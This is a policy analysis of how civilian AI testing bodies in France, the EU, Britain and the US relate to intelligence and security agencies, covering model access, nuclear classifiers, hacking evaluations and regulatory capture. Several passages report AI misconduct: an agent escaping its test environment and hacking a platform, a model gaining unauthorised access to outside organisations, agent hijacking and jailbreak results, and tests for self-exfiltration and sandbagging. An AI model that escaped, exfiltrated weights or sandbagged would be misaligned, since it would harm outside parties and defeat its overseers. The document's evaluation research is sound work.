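The French government announced the national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, shortly before Paris hosted an international AI summit. INESIA has no legal personality of its own. It is a federation of four existing bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national computer science institute; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a team of data scientists that helps regulators examine online platforms. Its tasks are to study AI risks to national security, support the enforcement of AI rules, and assess the performance and reliability of models.

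The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

The SGDSN prepares the meetings at which the president and ministers take defence and security decisions, oversees the rules for protecting state secrets, and is ANSSI's parent body. It is not an intelligence agency itself; the foreign service, the DGSE, belongs to the armed forces ministry, and the domestic service, the DGSI, belongs to the interior ministry. The SGDSN could therefore take a question from INESIA to whichever service might know the answer, without that service becoming one of the evaluators.

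France already does something like this for cyberattacks, through a coordination centre known as C4 that brings ANSSI together with the DGSE, the DGSI and the military's cyber command. It is not public whether these services give INESIA comparable help with AI models. Britain joined cyber defence and spying in 2016, but France at least keeps them separate, so an organisation that reports a software flaw to ANSSI is not reporting it to an agency that spies.

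The economy ministry wants French AI companies, above all the model developer Mistral, to succeed, so a French evaluator might feel pressure from industrial policy officials as well as security officials. Having two supervisors could protect INESIA, since each can check the other, but they could also agree to avoid an awkward subject.

INESIA cannot make a developer do anything. Article 88 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If INESIA found that a commercial model could help someone build a weapon, France would have to persuade the company to act or take the matter to the Commission. INESIA is also hard to compare with AISI because it relies on its members for people and money, whereas AISI has its own staff and budget.

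### The AI Office and the national security exclusion

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no authority over national security, which the Treaty on European Union leaves as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2 of the AI Act therefore excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself.

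Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies if a police force uses a system built for an army for ordinary law enforcement. The Act also applies to a general-purpose model that is for sale to banks and hospitals, even if an intelligence agency is a customer too.

The exclusion also does not stop the AI Office from examining dangers to security. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" includes harm to public security. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists four risks in particular for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The office therefore has to judge many of the same dangers as AISI.

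Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, traces the office's powers to three articles of the EU AI Act: 91 for documents, 92 for evaluations and 93 for corrective measures. The office can conduct an evaluation when the documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and it can hire independent experts to do the work.

The office used the first of these powers within about ten weeks of getting it, sending information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to Euronews reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office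 considered them insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It may not, because its duties mostly concern models on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent, at least, was still being tested. If it does not, the EU's powers are weakest before release, when a tester would most like to see a model.

Martino Lena points out that developers still partly define for themselves what "frontier" and "safe" mean, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The office could therefore obtain every document it asks for and still be unable to compare two companies' claims. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would help an inspector judge a developer's safety case, but it wouldn't reveal whether a terrorist group was trying to use the model.

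The office depends on others for that sort of knowledge. Developers must report serious incidents, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a systemic risk. In 2025 the Commission also sought contractors, for about €9 million, to help assess risks including weapons and hacking. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collects information about attacks and software flaws from national authorities.

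The EU's diplomatic service has an intelligence analysis unit, INTCEN, but it has no spies or interception stations. It works from open sources and from what national services choose to send it. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state can refuse to supply information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. So although the AI Office can fine an American company for withholding a document, it cannot make France or Germany share a threat assessment.

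Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. The teams would see how developers build and test their models, but they would learn little about foreign adversaries. By relying on open evidence, the office at least avoids having to give secret reasons for its orders.

### Who got the strongest models in 2026?

In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. ENISA would evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

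BDM reports five months of talks with Anthropic, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. Both can be right, because Anthropic announced the first restricted Mythos model in April and launched Mythos 5 in June.

This access came through negotiation and went to a cybersecurity agency that cannot issue fines. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, late in the talks, and may have encouraged Anthropic to agree. But the company was not solely responsible for the delay, because the American export controls of June had also interrupted access.

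Britain usually got models earlier, because leading developers let AISI test them before release. In late September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Politico reporting summarised by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official's explanation began, "Because they're American companies", and the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1.

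The administration withdrew the request after 17 days. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and the next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was again testing frontier models. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that these included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only legislation could give AISI a right to its privileged access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take that access for granted.

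France, like other member states, may benefit from ENISA's access, but there is no comparable public account of France's INESIA testing Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra before release.

AISI has the closest known ties to an intelligence agency and has generally had the earliest access to models, but its money and technical staff are a simpler explanation for that access than its intelligence ties. Developers were already giving it models before it changed its name and before Beaumont arrived. Britain's unusually close intelligence partnership with the United States did not prevent the interruption when the White House intervened. The partnership may have helped to end the interruption, but the public accounts mention only work with developers and the US government.

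There is just as little European evidence on whether legal powers would work better than voluntary cooperation. The AI Office has had its powers for four months, and no developer is publicly known to have refused it a model. AISI has had three directors and two parent departments since the start of 2025, so even the British arrangement has hardly been stable long enough to judge. The intelligence agencies' contribution is even harder to measure, because a secret tip that led AISI to a dangerous capability would probably not appear in its published report.

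## What would a civilian body miss without intelligence agencies?

Without intelligence agencies, a civilian body would probably have the largest gaps in its knowledge of nuclear weapons and of the plans of people who want to misuse a model. American law keeps anyone without a special clearance from seeing the correct answers to check a model's nuclear weapons answers against. The body would miss much less about models' hacking skills or about Chinese models that anyone can download. Civilian testers in Britain and the United States have published detailed results on both subjects, apparently without much help from classified information.

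The case for working closely with intelligence agencies depends on what a civilian body needs to know. Four kinds of knowledge matter: what hostile groups want and can already do, the secret technical knowledge needed to write or grade some tests, the state of foreign AI programmes, and attempts to steal models or infiltrate laboratories and testing bodies. Different institutions hold each kind, and open research can replace some of it.

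### What hostile groups want and can already do

An AI model's test score cannot show which step is holding a group back. Accurate instructions for growing a virus would help a group that has a sample but keeps failing to grow it much more than a group that has trained virologists but no sample. Uplift studies have a similar weakness because their results depend on who the volunteers are. A study of biology students may not show how much a model would help a group that employs people with doctorates.

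An intelligence agency can sometimes find out which of these groups exists by intercepting its messages or recruiting one of its members, which a civilian body should not do.

AI companies have some of the information a civilian body would miss without intelligence agencies, because they can see what people ask their models. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, the users ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists, and some unnamed users had attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. A civilian body could learn a lot just by asking companies for this kind of information.

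But a company may not know who is behind an account. Uren describes a Google report from May 2026 on state-backed and criminal groups that get anonymous access to the best models through relays and automated sign-ups. They keep opening new accounts, so free trials cover some of the cost. Google did not make clear how well this works. An agency already watching one of these groups might know, and might also know what the group did with the models' answers. If the group runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no AI company can see how it is used.

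Agencies do publish some of their conclusions. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence (reported in DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A warning like that is too general to help a tester decide what to test.

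### Nuclear weapons and the missing answer key

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a subject that outsiders cannot assess. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that weapons need), and the use of that material to produce energy. Other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists. In a review of fifty years of these rules, the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group noted that officials had inferred this idea from the Act and had followed the principle "when in doubt, classify".

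The government has since released a good deal of information, including the design of commercial and research reactors and the methods for producing heavy water, according to the Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026). A civilian tester could check a model's answers on those subjects against a textbook, but has nothing to check its answers on warhead design against. A physicist without a clearance could judge whether those answers sounded plausible, but a language model's wrong answers often do.

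A CAISI employee with an ordinary Top Secret clearance could read intelligence reports but not the relevant weapons data. Outside the Defense Department, people need the Energy Department's "Q" access to read weapons data classified Secret or Top Secret. The lower "L" access covers only Confidential data.

Even a tester's judgement of a model's answer may be secret. The Department of Energy warns that when American experts analyse a foreign weapons programme, their comments can reveal American technology: "A simple statement on the viability of the design would be enough." The same could apply if a tester wrote "this would work" next to the model's answer.

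### How Anthropic and the weapons experts built a filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, partly solved this problem by working with Anthropic. In April 2024 its experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Working there allowed people who knew the right answers to check the model's answers.

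After about a year of this, Anthropic and the NNSA started building a filter, called a classifier, that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs and kept it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic then turned the list into a working filter.

Testing the filter was harder, because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated more than 300 artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the filter and repeated the process.

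In preliminary testing, the filter caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were misses, which made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms out of 80 is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of 3% or slightly more. Among real users, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a 1% false alarm rate could make the real cases hard to find.

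The filter raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The filter also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gives no detection rate for real conversations, and one would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the filter missed.

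A civilian body could copy this method by asking the NNSA for warning signs and help with grading. Most of its staff would never need Q access, but they would have to trust the NNSA's list of warning signs without seeing the reasons behind it. The NNSA is a weapons agency inside a mostly civilian department, so this example supports close ties with weapons scientists more than with intelligence agencies.

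The partnership was also vulnerable to politics. In March 2026, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department was reviewing all of its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether the nuclear work continued. The wider dispute was still going on in September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). CAISI kept its own agreement with Anthropic during the dispute, which is a practical argument for giving a civilian body a part in such work.

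### What AISI found out about hacking

Hacking tests are much easier to grade. The testers build the target themselves, and the model either gets in or doesn't.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test of the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. One kind was "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden data, the flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

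These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to attack, from initial scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared to 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

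AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview's results were still improving near that limit, so an attacker with more money or time could probably achieve more with it. The model failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns the computers that control industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so we can learn little from the failure about its ability to attack the industrial ones.

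The results went out of date within weeks. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

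AISI, a civilian institute, measured a major change in hacking ability and told the public within about a month. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre may have advised it privately, but AISI's account mentions the centre only in connection with guidance for defenders.

AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An agency such as the NSA, which runs well-defended systems, is much better placed to find out. If Senator Warner's second-hand account is right, the NSA had already done so, and Mythos broke in within hours. AISI plans to build simulations with active monitoring and a response to intrusions, which should make its tests more realistic. The simulations will still rest on AISI's guess at what a serious defence looks like,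 unless someone who runs one helps design them.

### What CAISI found out about Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published its first large study of a Chinese developer, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

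The differences in security were larger. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey the attacker than agents using American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment. When testers used a common "jailbreaking" technique, which phrases requests to get round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

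None of this clearly required an intelligence agency's help. For earlier hijacking tests, CAISI had used AgentDojo, a free framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a messaging service. The federal agencies that helped build the private benchmarks may have contributed secret knowledge, but NIST does not name those agencies.

The April 2026 study of DeepSeek V4 Pro was more ambitious because it tried to measure how far behind China was. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also ran the model on computers it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the setup worked.

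To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from the results of many models, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It converted ability into a score where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

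By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap comes largely from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on that test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI also published results that were less flattering to American companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Later in 2026, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other downloadable models, and no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. The NSA might know whether a secret attack would succeed.

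All these studies cover models that Chinese companies chose to release. The eight-month estimate therefore excludes any much better model that a Chinese laboratory uses only internally or has given to the army. CAISI also can't work out from a downloaded model how many advanced chips its developer has or what the developer is training next. These are traditional subjects for intelligence agencies, and they matter for policy because a government that thinks it is eight months ahead may accept a delay that it would refuse if it thought it was two months ahead. They matter much less for judging whether a particular released model is dangerous.

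### Theft and infiltration

A civilian body can learn little from tests about who might steal a model. A company can put strong safeguards on a public service, but a thief who copies the model itself can remove them, and the body's report on those safeguards would not apply to the stolen copy. Ted Budd, the Republican senator who asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, also warned that the country could not ignore its adversaries' theft of technology. In his letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he added that hostile states might poison the data used to train models.

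Uren points out that the groups with anonymous access to leading models may be using them for "distillation", which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. This lets them copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the company's systems. The company can look for suspicious patterns in its traffic, but an intelligence agency that has penetrated the group could confirm what is happening.

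Civilian testers are also targets for foreign intelligence services. Developers sometimes give them models with weakened safeguards, and a foreign service could want those models, the private test questions, or early news of a dangerous weakness. A body that hires researchers from all over the world is probably easier to infiltrate than the NSA, and it would need help from intelligence agencies to vet its staff and detect intruders.

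Warnings about spies may be the best argument for a standing relationship with an agency. A civilian body knows when it needs help grading a nuclear test and can ask for it, but it can't ask for a warning about a spy whom nobody on its staff suspects. The agency has to volunteer the warning, and it is more likely to do so if it knows the people involved and trusts them to keep the source secret. But the body can receive such warnings without giving the agency any say over its tests. There is also very little public evidence about how often agencies warn AI companies or testers in this way, or how often the warnings are right.

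### Himes on early access, and what the NSA lacks

In May 2026, officials were arguing about who should evaluate models. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could help with hacking and cyber defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. Above all, he wanted the NSA to have the most capable hacking tools, because he said the government's "real computational brains" are there.

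The argument for giving the NSA early access is convincing. If a new model can find flaws in government networks, the people who defend those networks should have time to use it before an enemy does. The NSA can also judge whether a flaw is new or whether its own staff found it years ago, which a civilian tester often couldn't. But early access doesn't require the NSA to control the evaluation, and Himes did not say that it should. He thought that the Commerce Department should have a role too and that people "across the government" should be looking at what the models can do.

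He also warned that a long feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic would be a "massive liability" for national security. The following month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 amid that dispute, according to DiMolfetta. Some of the government's best hackers were temporarily unable to use one of the most important models, and a civilian body that relied on them to examine it might have been unable to get that done.

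Hacking is only one of the dangers, and Uren noted that biological and chemical weapons are "not exactly the expertise" that the NSA holds. To judge whether a laboratory method would work, the government needs health researchers, weapons laboratories and military scientists, some of whom already advise CAISI through the TRAINS taskforce. Biology also has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and most of what a tester needs is in scientific journals. A civilian body can therefore hire biologists to write and grade many of its tests, and go to the agencies mainly to ask who might want a biological weapon.

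### How many false alarms is a caught model worth?

Intelligence could help a body catch more dangerous models and still make its decisions worse, if it also led the body to flag many more safe ones. This could easily happen because agencies hear about many plots that never come to anything, and an analyst may suffer more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

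Suppose a civilian body tests 100 AI models, 10 of which are dangerous. It can use open tests alone or tests informed by intelligence.

| | Open tests | Tests informed by intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 6 | 9 |
| Dangerous models missed | 4 | 1 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged, on average | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 57% | 40% |

Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of flagging a safe one. The open tests cost 4M + 4.5F and the informed tests cost M + 13.5F. The informed tests are better if

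M + 13.5F < 4M + 4.5F,

which simplifies to M > 3F. Intelligence prevents three misses and causes nine extra false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss costs more than three times as much as a false alarm.

Almost everyone would accept that tradeoff for a model that could help start a pandemic, but many people wouldn't for one that makes a common type of fraud slightly easier. False alarms can also do harm. If the June export controls on Anthropic's two models were a false alarm, a body that made the same mistake nine more times would soon have little support among AI companies.

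The answer also depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. Assume the same error rates as before, with open tests catching 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones, while informed tests catch 90% and wrongly flag 15%. If 2 in 100 models are dangerous, the informed tests are better only when a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If 25 in 100 are dangerous, they are better whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. More capable models may be dangerous more often, which would strengthen the case for using intelligence even if the agencies get no better at their work.

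Open testers could also catch more dangerous models by flagging anything slightly suspicious. A fair comparison would let them flag as many models as the informed testers do, an average of 22.5 in the original example. If they picked the extra 12 at random from the models they had passed, they would catch only about 0.5 more dangerous models on average. The informed testers catch three more than the open testers originally did, so in this example the intelligence does help identify dangerous models. In practice, an agency could look better than the civilian testers merely because it was more cautious and flagged more models.

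The real values of nearly all these numbers are unknown. Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, partly because people disagree about how much harm a model has to make possible before it counts. No public figures show how many dangerous models open tests miss, or how many of those misses intelligence would prevent. The false alarm rates are also unknown, because a government that delays a model rarely finds out what would have happened if it hadn't. How bad a miss or a false alarm would be is partly a matter of judgement, and it differs between a biological weapon and a hacking tool.

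A government could measure some of this by giving the same models to an open team and a cleared team, keeping each from seeing the other's results, and later comparing their verdicts with what people managed to do with the models. No government is publicly known to have tried this.

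## What can a civilian body lose by working closely with security agencies?

A civilian body that works closely with security agencies can lose control over what it studies, the habit of checking what others tell it, and the cooperation of companies and foreign governments. The evidence of such losses is mixed so far. AISI stopped working on bias when it became a security institute, but it kept its work on loss of human control, and a minister announced the change publicly. AI companies have accepted some classified testing, though much of the industry would rather deal with a civilian body. The clearest case of lasting damage to trust abroad followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which led the EU's top court to strike down two agreements on transatlantic data transfers.

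### Capture and securitisation

Economists developed the idea of regulatory capture to explain why regulators so often favour the industries they regulate. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that a small industry with a lot at stake will usually out-organise a large public in which each person has little at stake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Capture does not require bad faith, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it need not be corrupt.

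Security agencies fit the theory of regulatory capture awkwardly, because they belong to the government and protecting the country is a public purpose. But they have interests of their own, such as getting early access to a model, keeping its flaws secret or winning a larger budget. *Law Proofing the Future* identifies three conditions that make capture more likely in technology: fast innovation, a regulator that knows less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few hands. A small AI testing body that deals with the NSA faces all three. Secrecy law also makes the knowledge gap harder to close, and a civilian tester can't order the NSA to hand over documents as a regulator often can with a company.

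*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a high standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the move and acted to bring it about. Outsiders could almost never prove that an intelligence agency had intended and acted to bring about such a move, so they have to look for patterns, all of which also have innocent explanations.

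Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the international relations theory of securitisation in *Security* (1998). Somebody presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the audience accepts this, the government can justify measures outside normal politics, such as unusual secrecy. This can happen without any agency lobbying for it, and the theory does not settle whether the threat is real.

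By this standard, Britain went only part of the way when it renamed AISI. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented AI as a security matter at a security conference, but he also explained himself to Parliament, and freedom of information law still covers the institute. The United States went further in 2026, when it adopted a classified benchmark and stopped CAISI's reports on American models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government also did not release the testing framework it finalised in August.

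### Which harms did AISI and CAISI drop?

If security agencies were narrowing a civilian body's agenda, it would drop the subjects they had no use for and keep the ones they cared about. The same thing would happen if ministers openly changed their priorities, another body took over a subject, or one danger grew faster than the rest. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying claims about AI safety, observes that the British and American institutes and the international AI summits all moved away from "safety" in their names, but that each change had its own cause.

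AISI's agenda is easier to check because the UK government published a baseline. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four priorities for testing: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written after the institute was renamed, lists six areas of risk.

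| Harm | 2023 plan | Agenda after the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, and chemical and biological weapons | Priority | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Priority | Kept |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of effects on society | Kept, as "human influence" |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Cybercrime only | Expanded, with a new team |
| Overreliance on AI, unstable markets, lost jobs | Not a testing priority | Added, as "societal resilience" |
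| Bias and discrimination | Part of effects on society | Dropped |
| Privacy | Part of effects on society | Not a listed area |

The government played down what it had dropped. A science department spokesperson said that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which promised work on all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The spokesperson's claim is more defensible for freedom of speech, which was not among the 2023 testing priorities.

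The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept working on loss of control. It built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out another model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job. AISI also planned tests for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly so that testers underestimate it. Its website lists seven examples of its research areas, three of which (alignment, control and autonomy) concern AI systems that don't do what people want. In November 2026 its directors were still warning the prime minister about the limits of safety methods.

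None of this looks like an agenda that a spy agency wrote. GCHQ has no obvious need for research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users, but in April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how to reduce it. But the comparison can't rule out less visible changes. The published agenda gives no details of AISI's work on dangerous science, and the institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Outsiders wouldn't notice if it dropped a subject from the unpublished part.

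The American record is less complete. In March 2025, before the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, Wired reported that new instructions to its partner organisations had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and had asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". CAISI's current mandate concentrates on hacking, weapons and foreign models. It doesn't name loss of control as a danger, but the centre's recent guidance on incidents during training and evaluation is relevant to it. For a time, the administration also asked CAISI to look for a different kind of bias, Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. That was an elected government's choice, and the mandate's promise to fight foreign regulation of American technology serves companies at least as much as intelligence agencies.

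The loss of bias research matters even if security agencies haven't captured the institute. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address harms such as bias. Kyle answered that other programmes in his department covered them, but the government has since broken up that department, so his answer needs updating. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the narrower scope also gave the people AI affects fewer ways to challenge the institute. Campaigners who could argue about a published study of biased hiring, for example, have little to say about a weapons test they can't see.

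### AI Now's criticism, and two replies

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the renaming for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), was concerned about AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could give AI systems a "clean chit" for military use before they were ready. Attackers might exploit flaws in such systems or extract the sensitive data used to train them. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

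Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race with China lowers the standard that military AI has to meet and so weakens national security. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and that society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. The paper argues that nobody has set a comparable limit for AI through democratic debate, and that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with arms-race talk.

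AI Now's paper is a serious warning about securitisation, but it mainly blames technologists rather than security agencies, and its remedy is the established engineering standards that already govern defence systems. If working with a defence laboratory brought those standards into AISI's tests, AI Now would have reason to welcome the collaboration. AISI also refuses to certify any model as safe, which limits the risk that its tests will be taken as approval, although an army that wanted to buy a model could still treat the lack of an alarming result that way.

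The new, narrower remit may have helped AISI work in more depth, which is one reply to critics of the change, but nobody can separate the remit's effect from that of the budget. AISI had more than 80 automated hacking tests by the time of its research agenda, and its later simulations of company networks were among the most informative public tests of Mythos Preview. But it also had far more money than its counterparts, and dropping bias from its remit probably freed few people who could have built a hacking simulation.

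Another reply is that politicians will keep funding a body with a security mission. The Biden administration created CAISI's predecessor, which survived under an administration that repealed Biden's main AI order on its first day. A new name and a focus on national security may well have saved it. But the centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News, and it reportedly started with the same amount.

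### Staff from one community

Hiring mostly from the agencies could change a civilian body's judgement without anyone ordering the change. People who have spent their careers tracking hostile states will probably think of those states first. If this happened, outsiders would see agency veterans in most senior posts, a steady flow of staff back to the agencies, and veterans making different decisions from colleagues with other backgrounds. But a body might also hire this way because few people with a clearance understand both AI and intelligence, and most of them have worked for an agency.

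Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw Adam Beaumont's move from GCHQ to run AISI as a step towards defence and away from safety. Beaumont's later return to GCHQ fits the pattern that critics look for, but AISI's work under him fits it less well. During his time, AISI published the sycophancy study and detailed results on Mythos Preview's hacking. A director who put GCHQ's secrecy first might have kept those results private, although GCHQ also benefits when British companies learn that they need better defences.

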